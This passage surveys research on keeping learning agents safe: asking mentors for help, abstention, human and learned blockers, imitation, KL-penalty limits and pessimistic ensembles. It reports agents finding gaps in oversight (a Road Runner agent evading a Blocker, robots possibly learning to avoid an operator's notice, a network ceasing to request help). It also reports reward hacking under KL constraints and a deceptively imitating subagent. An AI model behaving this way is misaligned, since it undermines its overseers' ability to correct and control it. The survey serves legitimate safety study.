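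The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to be learned in settings where mistakes don't matter. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for a doctor who operates on every spot above some unknown size, and 10,000 in the example with 10,000 sections. Simplicity in this sense is enough if the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in small regions. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the class must meet a stricter condition.

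The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and lowers the weight of any policy that doesn't match the mentor's answers. It draws a policy according to these weights and finds the action that policy would take. If the mentor has already given that action as an answer for a similar enough input, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate.

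The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each one adds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over $T=1{,}000{,}000$ rounds with one-dimensional inputs, the agent makes about $T^{1/3}=100$ mistakes, each adding about $T^{-2/3}=0.0001$ to the risk, for a total of 0.01. It asks for help about $T^{5/6}=100{,}000$ times. For $n$-dimensional inputs, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of requests grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

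### Reward without a way back

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve nothing else. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to reward in MDPs with infinitely many states, where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. They object to measuring an agent only from the position it has already reached, as the results for Mentee and the 2020 agent do. They define regret by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state and running them separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, even if it behaves perfectly in Hell.

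The proof uses the fact that payoffs never influence what the agent does, so the guarantee from the first paper holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One such function can be the probability of staying out of a particular set of states. The agent therefore can't be much more likely than the mentor to end up in any set of states, and a shortfall in reward can come only from ending up in worse states or acting worse once there. The total shortfall is at most $T+1$ times the catastrophe regret, which is small enough for the average shortfall per step to shrink to zero.

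Both the shortfall in reward and the number of requests grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Over a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks for help on about 3% of steps for $n=1$, 53% for $n=10$ and 93% for $n=100$. A robot's camera image has far more than a hundred dimensions, although a good description of it might have fewer. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in this sequel that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Besides the poor rates, it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody knows how to build one. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could reduce the number of requests considerably.

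### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut argue that it may be impractical to have a human supervisor for every deployed system, and that an agent may have to stay safe on its own until help arrives. In their model, the agent already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. In each round, it either commits to following that policy or abstains for a reward of 0. Committing can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs and is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar input.

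The two negative results from the first section, on widely spread inputs and on inputs that are all unfamiliar, have short proofs. For the first, suppose committing on input $x$ earns $1-L\lVert x\rVert$, and inputs lie more than $r$ away from the origin with probability $1/r$ for every $r\ge 1$. Then the average distance is infinite, and so is the expected regret from always committing in the first round. For the second, suppose every input is at distance $T$, where committing earns either 1 every time or $1-LT$ every time. An agent that never commits loses $T$ in the good case, and an agent that commits even once loses at least $LT-1$ in the bad case. Either way, the regret grows in proportion to $T$.

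Their algorithm draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and keeps a running average of the rewards in each. Inside a cube, the agent commits until even an optimistic reading of the average is negative, and abstains there from then on. So the agent is pessimistic about distant inputs and optimistic about nearby ones. Apart from constant factors, the expected regret is at most

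$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\cdot P(\lVert x\rVert\ge \ln T)$$

The second term comes from abstaining on distant inputs where committing would have been fine. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per round slowly shrinks to zero. In one dimension, the first term is larger than $T$ after a million rounds and still about 8% of $T$ after a trillion.

The agent also accepts larger losses when it has longer to make up for them. With $L=1$ and a million rounds, it may risk losing almost 14 in a single round in which it could gain at most 1. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model can be repaired over a long enough horizon. The model also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is true for a program screening loan applications but not for one landing an aircraft.

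| Design | What the helper must do | Requests for help | Assumed about the world | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Explore safely | Probability goes to 0, with no rate | Its probabilities are computable | Eventually matches the mentor |
| Delegative agent | Never enter a trap; sometimes act optimally | About $H^{1/4}$ for a horizon of $H$ | One of $N$ known finite MDPs | Regret of about $H^{3/4}$ against the best policy |
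| Asking to avoid catastrophe | Follow a fixed, learnable policy | About $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | Local generalization | Added risk of about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ |
| Asking under irreversible dynamics | Follow a fixed, learnable policy | About $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | Local generalization; fully visible states | Reward shortfall of about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Abstention | No helper | None | Abstaining is safe; rewards change gradually | Regret of about $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$, plus what it forgoes on distant inputs |

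### Knowing a safe action or recognising every dangerous one

The mentors in these designs only have to show what they would do. An older approach, described in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), gives the human a harder job. In its experiments, a person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. After four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over permanently.

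The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which could happen in many ways, the method reduced the rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame.

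Saunders and colleagues also tried punishing catastrophes without blocking them, and those agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game with the Blocker in place, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. Such an agent needs permanent protection, however well it has behaved so far.

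If a robot has fifty possible moves, a mentor needs to know one that is safe, while an overseer who blocks unsafe moves has to judge whichever one the robot proposes. Ebtekar and Cohen count this as an advantage of their agent over human blocking. Cohen and colleagues view blocking more favourably, comparing it to keyhole surgery because it interferes as little as possible with an agent that is otherwise doing well. They prefer it wherever the overseer can reliably recognise danger. But a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. An experienced trader would never stumble on the forty trades that crash a market, but might approve each one if an agent proposed them one at a time.

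### The cost of a person's time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a human overseer needs as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to see. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would make an attempt only once in about 100,000 frames, and the same training would take 110 days. The safer the agent, the longer the human has to wait for examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to discover, the estimate is at least a year.

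Designs in which the agent asks for help avoid this problem, because the human doesn't have to watch the uneventful stretches. At 0.8 seconds per answer, the roughly 32,000 requests in the one-dimensional case would take about seven hours. But somebody has to be on call for all one million steps, and a person who hasn't been watching may need much longer than 0.8 seconds to understand the situation.

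Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, reduced the need for monitoring in simulated control tasks. Their agents learn to recognise and avoid states they can't leave unaided, and call for help if they enter one anyway. For example, a robot arm might push an object off a table and be unable to retrieve it. These agents needed fewer interventions than earlier methods. Calling for help after the mistake works when a person can pick the object up again, but it is too late if the mistake is a catastrophe in Plaut and colleagues' sense. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), robot-learning systems still generally rely on an operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction.

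### Mentors who err and mentors who inherit trouble

A merely unskilled mentor does little harm, as Mentee's random walker showed. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulates a learner that updates on data from a flawed expert. An expert who often picked wrong actions at random was useless at worst. An adversarial expert who mostly misled the learner was worse than no expert, because the learner came to believe it was in a completely different world. A mentor's consistent error could do similar damage in the asking-for-help designs, since the agent reuses each answer for all similar inputs.

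None of these designs checks the mentor's actions, so they can't prevent the mentor from making a fatal slip. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal slip per action has about a 10% chance of making at least one over 100,000 actions. Asking for help less often reduces risk as well as the mentor's workload, as long as the agent is safer than its mentor when it acts alone. Plaut and colleagues say people should perhaps avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

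A mentor who can recognize safe actions also can't help once none is left. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment. They point out that the mistake that loses a point in Pong often comes hundreds of frames earlier. A mentor who takes over just before the ball passes the paddle is then too late to save the point.

The theorems differ in how they treat handovers in hopeless states. Mentee's benchmark starts from the agent's current position, so handing over in a hopeless state doesn't count against it. The 2024 regret has a similar gap because it compares the agent and the mentor on the inputs the agent met, even if the agent's own actions led to them. The delegative design requires the advisor to be sane in every state, but its agent also avoids creating hopeless states because it takes only actions it has cleared as safe. The 2025 result protects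 the mentor most directly by keeping the agent's states statistically close to those the mentor would have reached alone, so the mentor rarely takes over in an unfamiliar state.

### Learning when help comes

An agent might also learn to control when its helper steps in. The idealised designs mostly avoid giving it a reason to do so. Mentee plans as though its own policy would stay in force, and the delegative agent follows policies for worlds without delegation. The agents in Plaut and colleagues' two papers don't pursue reward directly. None of these agents compares what would happen if it asked for help with what would happen if it didn't.

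Trained agents can find gaps in their oversight without planning to. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and collect more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had presumably seen few frames like that, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Correcting mistakes in the training labels for twenty minutes and then retraining cut the rate by a factor of 20. The agent had no model of the Blocker and found the gap by trial and error, so an agent that did model its overseer could presumably find such gaps much faster.

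Some training methods give a robot a direct incentive to avoid intervention. *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of each human intervention as a negative reward, so the robot learns to avoid whatever makes the operator step in. Usually that means avoiding danger, but it could also mean avoiding the operator's notice. *UniIntervene++* itself uses a second learned agent to decide when to intervene, with human takeover as a backstop. Because this agent trains alongside the robot's policy, the policy might learn where the agent fails to react, as the Road Runner agent did with the Blocker.

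The same problem could affect the similarity check in the asking-for-help theorems. The proofs assume the distance between inputs is known, but in a trained system a neural network would have to estimate it. If that network also learned from reward, and each request for help slightly reduced the agent's reward, training could lead the network to represent unfamiliar inputs as familiar. The agent would then stop asking for help in the situations where it most needed it.

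## Can an agent stay safe by staying close to a demonstrator?

An *imitation learner* learns to predict what a demonstrator, usually a human, would do in each situation, and then does that. It pursues no reward, so it has no reason to tamper with one or to keep its helper from stepping in. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept its extinction, so an imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would be imitating any human extremely poorly.

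The first part of this argument is weaker than the second. People may not have taken over the world only because they lacked the ability, so history doesn't show what someone with the ability would do. But this weakness matters only if the imitator somehow becomes much more capable than the people it copies.

Most of the paper answers six arguments that imitators are dangerous. One, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator biased towards simple explanations might mistake careful human work for optimal planning, and then plan optimally itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that even the most careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result. They add that a model that behaved like a human in most situations and optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated.

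Another argument, from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a network might contain a subagent with its own goals, which imitates the demonstrator well during training just to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter reply that some other part of the network would have to do the imitating. They say the subagent would only approve that part's output, which "a rock could do", so training would tend to replace the subagent with something more useful.

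### Imitating pessimistically

These replies assume that the imitator is already good. While it is still learning, one mistake can lead it into situations that the demonstrator never gets into, where it makes more mistakes. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that if an imitator errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per action in the demonstrator's usual situations, its errors over an episode of $T$ steps can total as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01\%$ and $T=100$, that is one error per episode. Like the other theorists of the time, they assumed that the environment restarts after each episode.

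Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for environments that never restart. As the 2020 agent does with mentor-models, it keeps a posterior over demonstrator-models and updates it only when the demonstrator acts. It ranks the models by weight, and the $n$th model $\pi_n$ belongs to the plausible set $\Pi^\alpha$ if

$$w(\pi_n\mid h_{<t})\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\pi_m\mid h_{<t})$$

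The designers choose $\alpha$, and a smaller value makes the set larger. The imitator then takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it:

$$\pi^i(a\mid h_{<t})=\min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi(a\mid h_{<t})$$

If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, $\theta$, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

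Suppose two models are plausible and there are two actions:

| | Left | Right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If model 1 is correct, both models start with a weight of 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.005, model 2 drops out after about two dozen answers on average. After that, the imitator acts exactly as the demonstrator would and never asks again.

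Before that, the total probability that the agent or the demonstrator goes right is $0.1+0.3\times0.1=0.13$, compared with 0.1 for the demonstrator alone. In general, as long as the true model is in the plausible set, no action is more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator alone. These factors multiply over time, so bad events stay unlikely only if $\theta$ shrinks quickly.

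The true model $\pi^d$ stays in the set forever with a probability of at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is its prior weight. This follows from the same martingale argument as in the 2020 safety theorem. For the requests, Cohen and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\right]\ \le\ s,\qquad s=|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. As with the 2020 agent, the chance of asking goes to 0, but the requests may never stop. The bound even permits $\theta_t=1/\sqrt{t}$, which means about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

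The safety result concerns any bad event that would happen within $t$ steps with probability $p$ if the demonstrator chose every action. If the environment treats the imitator's actions and the demonstrator's alike, the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the set is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

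This goes to 0 as $p$ does, but only about as fast as $1/(\ln(1/p))^3$. In the two-action example, $s$ is about a billion, and over a thousand steps the bound falls below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $10^{-43{,}000}$. In practice, the theorem therefore covers only things the demonstrator would never do.

The imitator may do much better than its bounds. In a simulated travel agency, it learned to recommend restaurants to three clients, each with random but consistent tastes, who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match them. It considered about half a million demonstrator-models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the theorem's bound $s$ for this set-up is about $2\times10^{50}$. But the simulation met the theorem's least realistic assumption, that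 one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly. The designers also have to set $\alpha$ well below the true model's prior weight, which they usually can't know.

### Rewarding an agent for staying close

An imitator has little prospect of doing much better than its demonstrator, which is the main reason Cohen and Hutter gave for preferring their 2020 agent. Developers of language models commonly use a compromise. They start with a *base policy* that predicts what humans would write, then train the model for reward while penalising it for diverging from the base policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

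$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base policy, $r$ is the reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Suppose the base policy takes a usual action 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time. A policy that takes each action half the time has a divergence of $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx1.6$ *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A policy that always takes the odd action has a divergence of $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats. If the base policy never took the odd action, any policy that sometimes took it would have an infinite divergence.

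Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which developers trained the reward model, where its scores are more reliable. The best policy under the penalty is a tilted version of the base policy:

$$\pi^*(a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. If the usual action earns 0.6 and the unusual one earns 1, then $\lambda=0.1$ raises the chance of the unusual action from 1% to 36%, and $\lambda=0.05$ raises it to 97%.

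The penalty rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability, which seems attractive for safety. But the base policy only predicts what a trusted demonstrator would do. Suppose the demonstrator would never take the odd action, and the 1% reflects only the predictor's uncertainty. The base policy is still an excellent predictor, with $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{base})$ at just 0.01 nats. But if an agent copies the base policy exactly, so that its divergence from that policy is zero, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$ is infinite.

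### Why a good predictor is a weak constraint

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024; published at UAI 2025) proves that a reward-maximiser can exploit this uncertainty. The base policy in the paper, $\xi$, is an ideal Bayesian imitator. It treats every program as a possible description of the demonstrator and halves a program's prior weight for every extra bit of length. It then averages the programs' predictions, weighting each by its program's posterior probability.

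Let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time, let $U$ be the function that the agent maximises, and let $v$ be any value below the best that it could expect to achieve. Then some policy $\pi$ has a value above $v$ and a divergence, measured in bits over the rest of the agent's life, of less than

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

$K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$, and $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. $K(U)$ is small if $U$ just adds up rewards. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The third term is harder to interpret, but we can adjust $v$ slightly to make the product simple. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrator behaved or on how long the agent will run.

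The proof extends each program that might describe the demonstrator. The extended program follows the original until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows that instead. This adds at most $\Delta$ bits, so the extended program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. Both make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no earlier data can change this ratio. When $E$ happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the base policy's posterior weight is therefore on programs that predict the demonstrator will start maximising reward. The base policy gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the maximising policy gives it, so the divergence is at most $\Delta$ bits.

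The 2020 safety theorem uses the same kind of copy, one that no data can refute. Such a copy gives a pessimistic agent a reason to hold back, but it lets a KL-constrained agent behave drastically without violating its constraint.

The agent incurs the divergence $\Delta$ only once, so if $\Delta$ is 50 bits (about 35 nats), the average over a million steps is 0.00005 bits per step. The agent can also wait, copying the base policy with no divergence until something simple and new happens. Even reaching a step with a simple number, such as $2^{40}$, counts.

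More demonstrations hardly help. Simple unprecedented events become rarer, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

This is consistent with the case for pure imitation. The programs in the proof are the needlessly complicated models that Cohen and Hutter dismissed in their reply to Krueger. An imitator that samples from its predictions has a negligible chance of following a model with a weight of $2^{-50}$, whereas an optimiser can seek that model out and follow it almost every time.

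The theorem shows only that a KL constraint allows near-maximal reward. To conclude that this is dangerous, one also needs the tampering argument or another reason to think that near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour. The theorem also assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor, and no real predictor is one.

### The silent teacher

To test whether the argument might apply in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's side and also served as the base policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. An episode lasted 256 tokens (word fragments), so shorter turns left room for more rewards.

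The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but had trouble tuning it. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty kept it from learning anything. They therefore built a policy network that limits its total divergence to 10 or 20 nats per episode.

The agents learned to say nothing, after which the student tended to say nothing back, and the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. An agent with a 20-nat budget could use much of it on the first few silences. Mixtral then predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. The 10-nat agents used most of their budget in the same way but had only moderate success.

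GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained base model to the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the episodes without raising the budgets, the average divergence per token fell by half. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The researchers concluded that developers should watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

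A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy does once in about 22,000 episodes. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, Mixtral is more likely to stay silent than the people it learned from, as the theory predicts for simple behaviour.

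The experiment tests only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward, so the results don't show that reward-maximising policies are simple in general. No unprecedented event triggers the change either. The evidence comes from seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The researchers also suggest that their theory helps explain an earlier finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that optimising a flawed reward too much eventually lowers the true reward, even when the divergence is only moderate.

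### A pessimistic base policy

The proposed remedy is to replace the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one from 2021. As long as the true model is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. In the KL formula, a smaller base-policy probability $\pi_0(a)$ makes the divergence larger, so any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator.

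Suppose the 1% for the odd action came from two equally likely models, one in which the demonstrator never takes it and one in which they take it 2% of the time. The penalty for always taking the odd action is 4.6 nats with the Bayesian base policy but infinite with the pessimistic one, because one plausible model gives that action zero probability. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

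Even ordinary behaviour diverges from the new base policy wherever the models disagree. With probabilities of 0.6 for left and 0.1 for right, as in the earlier table, the closest policy that always acts still diverges by $\ln(1/0.7)\approx0.36$ nats per step, so it would use up a budget of 20 nats in 56 steps. The agent must therefore be able to ask for help instead of acting, or to refuse if no demonstrator is available.

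Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation. Companies can train predictors like Mixtral with standard methods, but those methods produce a single prediction rather than the minimum across all plausible models. An ensemble of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. If every model makes the same mistake, taking the minimum doesn't correct it.

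Pessimistic imitators also have difficulty with long outputs. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.9 at every token, the imitator has a 0.003% chance of writing 100 tokens without asking for help. Very low probabilities can also destabilise training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports that when a learned model of the demonstrator becomes too certain of its predictions, the KL penalty and its gradients explode and performance can collapse. A base policy that gives some actions zero probability might cause similar problems.

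The nearest practical method is probably the one that Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose for combining several models when some of them may be unsafe. Their algorithm picks a model at random and samples an output $y$ from it. If $p_{(1)}(y)\le\dots\le p_{(k)}(y)$ are the probabilities that the $k$ models give to this output, in increasing order, the algorithm accepts it with probability

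$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{(i)}(y)}$$

Here $s$ is the number of models that the user assumes are safe (not the bound $s$ from the imitation theorem). After $R$ rejections the algorithm gives no answer. With two models, $s=1$ and a single try, it produces each output with the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it acts as a pessimistic imitator that abstains instead of asking. For any set of unsafe outputs, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, even though nobody knows which models those are.

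Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. With $s=2$, consensus sampling never leaked it, and it abstained 37% of the time with one try and never with four. This was an easy test, because the unsafe source put all its probability on its own encoded image. For language models, the overlap between even two safe models may shrink exponentially with the length of the output, so the algorithm might almost always abstain. It also only combines existing models and doesn't optimise for reward.

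### Other penalties and other failures

The theorem applies to KL divergence, so a different penalty might avoid it. Cohen and colleagues found one alternative much worse: *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. When this distance is limited, the only actions that become more likely than under the base policy are ones that maximise expected reward, even if the base policy perfectly copies the demonstrator.

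But some measures are stricter than KL. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments with flawed rewards, and found that *chi-squared divergence* often prevented reward hacking better:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}-1$$

Suppose we set each limit just high enough for the agent to always do something that the base policy does 1% of the time. This gives 4.6 nats for KL and 99 for chi-squared. If a harmful plan has a probability of $2^{-50}$ under the base policy, the KL limit allows the agent to carry it out about 15% of the time, and the chi-squared limit allows it about once in 3.4 million times. A limit on chi-squared divergence over the agent's whole life would therefore greatly weaken the theorem's conclusion. It would also restrict useful plans that the base policy rarely follows just as tightly.

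*Correlated Proxies* also found that penalising changes in how often the agent reaches each situation worked consistently better than penalising changes in its choice of actions. In a glucose-control environment, for example, the first penalty directly keeps glucose levels from drifting too far.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes another way for KL penalties to fail, which doesn't require an uncertain base policy. The paper treats the measured reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, the agent can raise its average reward by occasionally producing outputs with extreme errors. Suppose outputs with a reward of at least a million have a probability of $10^{-12}$ under the base policy. Raising this to $10^{-5}$ adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence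 from the base policy is only about 0.00015 nats. The average reward can therefore grow without limit while the outputs become no more useful.

Limiting the range of rewards prevents this failure, but not the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, where $U$ already lies between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then usefulness can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They examined two open reward models, which seemed light-tailed, but they concede that errors probably aren't independent of usefulness in practice.

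More recent experiments support looking for alternatives to a constant KL penalty, though they don't test the theorem. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards solutions where small changes to the network have little effect on the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments, including some where the model could learn to fool an automated judge. *GARDO* (2025) reports that KL penalties reduce reward hacking in image generators but slow learning and discourage useful new behaviour. It therefore varies the penalty according to uncertainty, which is closer to pessimism than a constant penalty is.

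Staying close to a demonstrator limits what the agent can achieve under any of these penalties. Cohen and colleagues expect their pessimistic design to reach "decently-superhuman performance" at best. In a LessWrong discussion of their paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter wrote that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past normal behaviour probably is too. The first commenter disagreed, because a person can recognise a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps that led to it.

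## Does pessimism work in trained neural networks?

No computer can run the agents in the safety theorems, so engineers build pessimistic agents that use a handful of trained neural networks in place of the plausible set. These agents have done well in tests with simulated robots, a model race car and small language models. But their caution depends on how accurately they estimate their own uncertainty, and those estimates tend to be worst in situations unlike the training data, where accuracy matters most.

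### Three ways to approximate the worst case

The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty. Engineers train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, and the agent rates each action $a$ by

$$\bar{Q}(a)-\lambda\,\sigma(a)$$

Here $\bar{Q}(a)$ is the average of the networks' estimates of the action's value, $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Networks that have seen plenty of data about an action should agree about it, so their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Alternatively, the agent can rate the action by the lowest of the estimates:

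$$\min_i Q_i(a)$$

Suppose an ensemble of three networks estimates the values of a familiar plan and two new ones, with $\lambda=1$:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | With penalty | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| New plan A | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| New plan B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

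An agent that ranks plans by their average estimate prefers either new plan to the familiar one. The penalty and the minimum both rule out plan A, though the penalty would be too weak if $\lambda$ were below about 0.33. Plan B passes both tests because the networks give it similar estimates. If plan B's true value is 0.1, all three networks share an error that neither method can detect.

Adding more networks helps only if their errors are independent. If each network has an independent 20% chance of overrating a bad plan, three networks all overrate it 0.8% of the time and five networks 0.03% of the time. If they overrate it for the same reason, such as a gap in their shared training data, the chance that all of them overrate it stays at 20%, however many there are.

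A third approach trains the kind of adversary that Cohen suggested, which looks for a plausible world-model where the agent's plan goes badly:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\,:\,\mathcal{L}(\nu)\,\le\,\mathcal{L}_{\min}+\varepsilon}\ V_\nu^\pi$$

$\mathcal{L}(\nu)$ is the world-model's prediction error on the data, $\mathcal{L}_{\min}$ is the lowest error that training can reach, and $\varepsilon$ is how far a plausible model's error may exceed that minimum. For plan B, the adversary could start from one of the three networks and adjust it to lower the plan's value while leaving the network's predictions about familiar plans intact. If the data contain nothing about plan B, the adversary should be able to push the plan's value far below 0.91. But it has to search an enormous space of networks and may miss the one that gives the plan the lowest value. Training can also be unstable, because the policy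 and the adversary each keep changing the problem the other has to solve.

Ordinary training does not lead a network to predict a sudden disaster that never occurred in the data. An ensemble will therefore almost certainly lack a network that predicts one, which the 2020 safety theorem relies on, though a good enough adversary might find such a network.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

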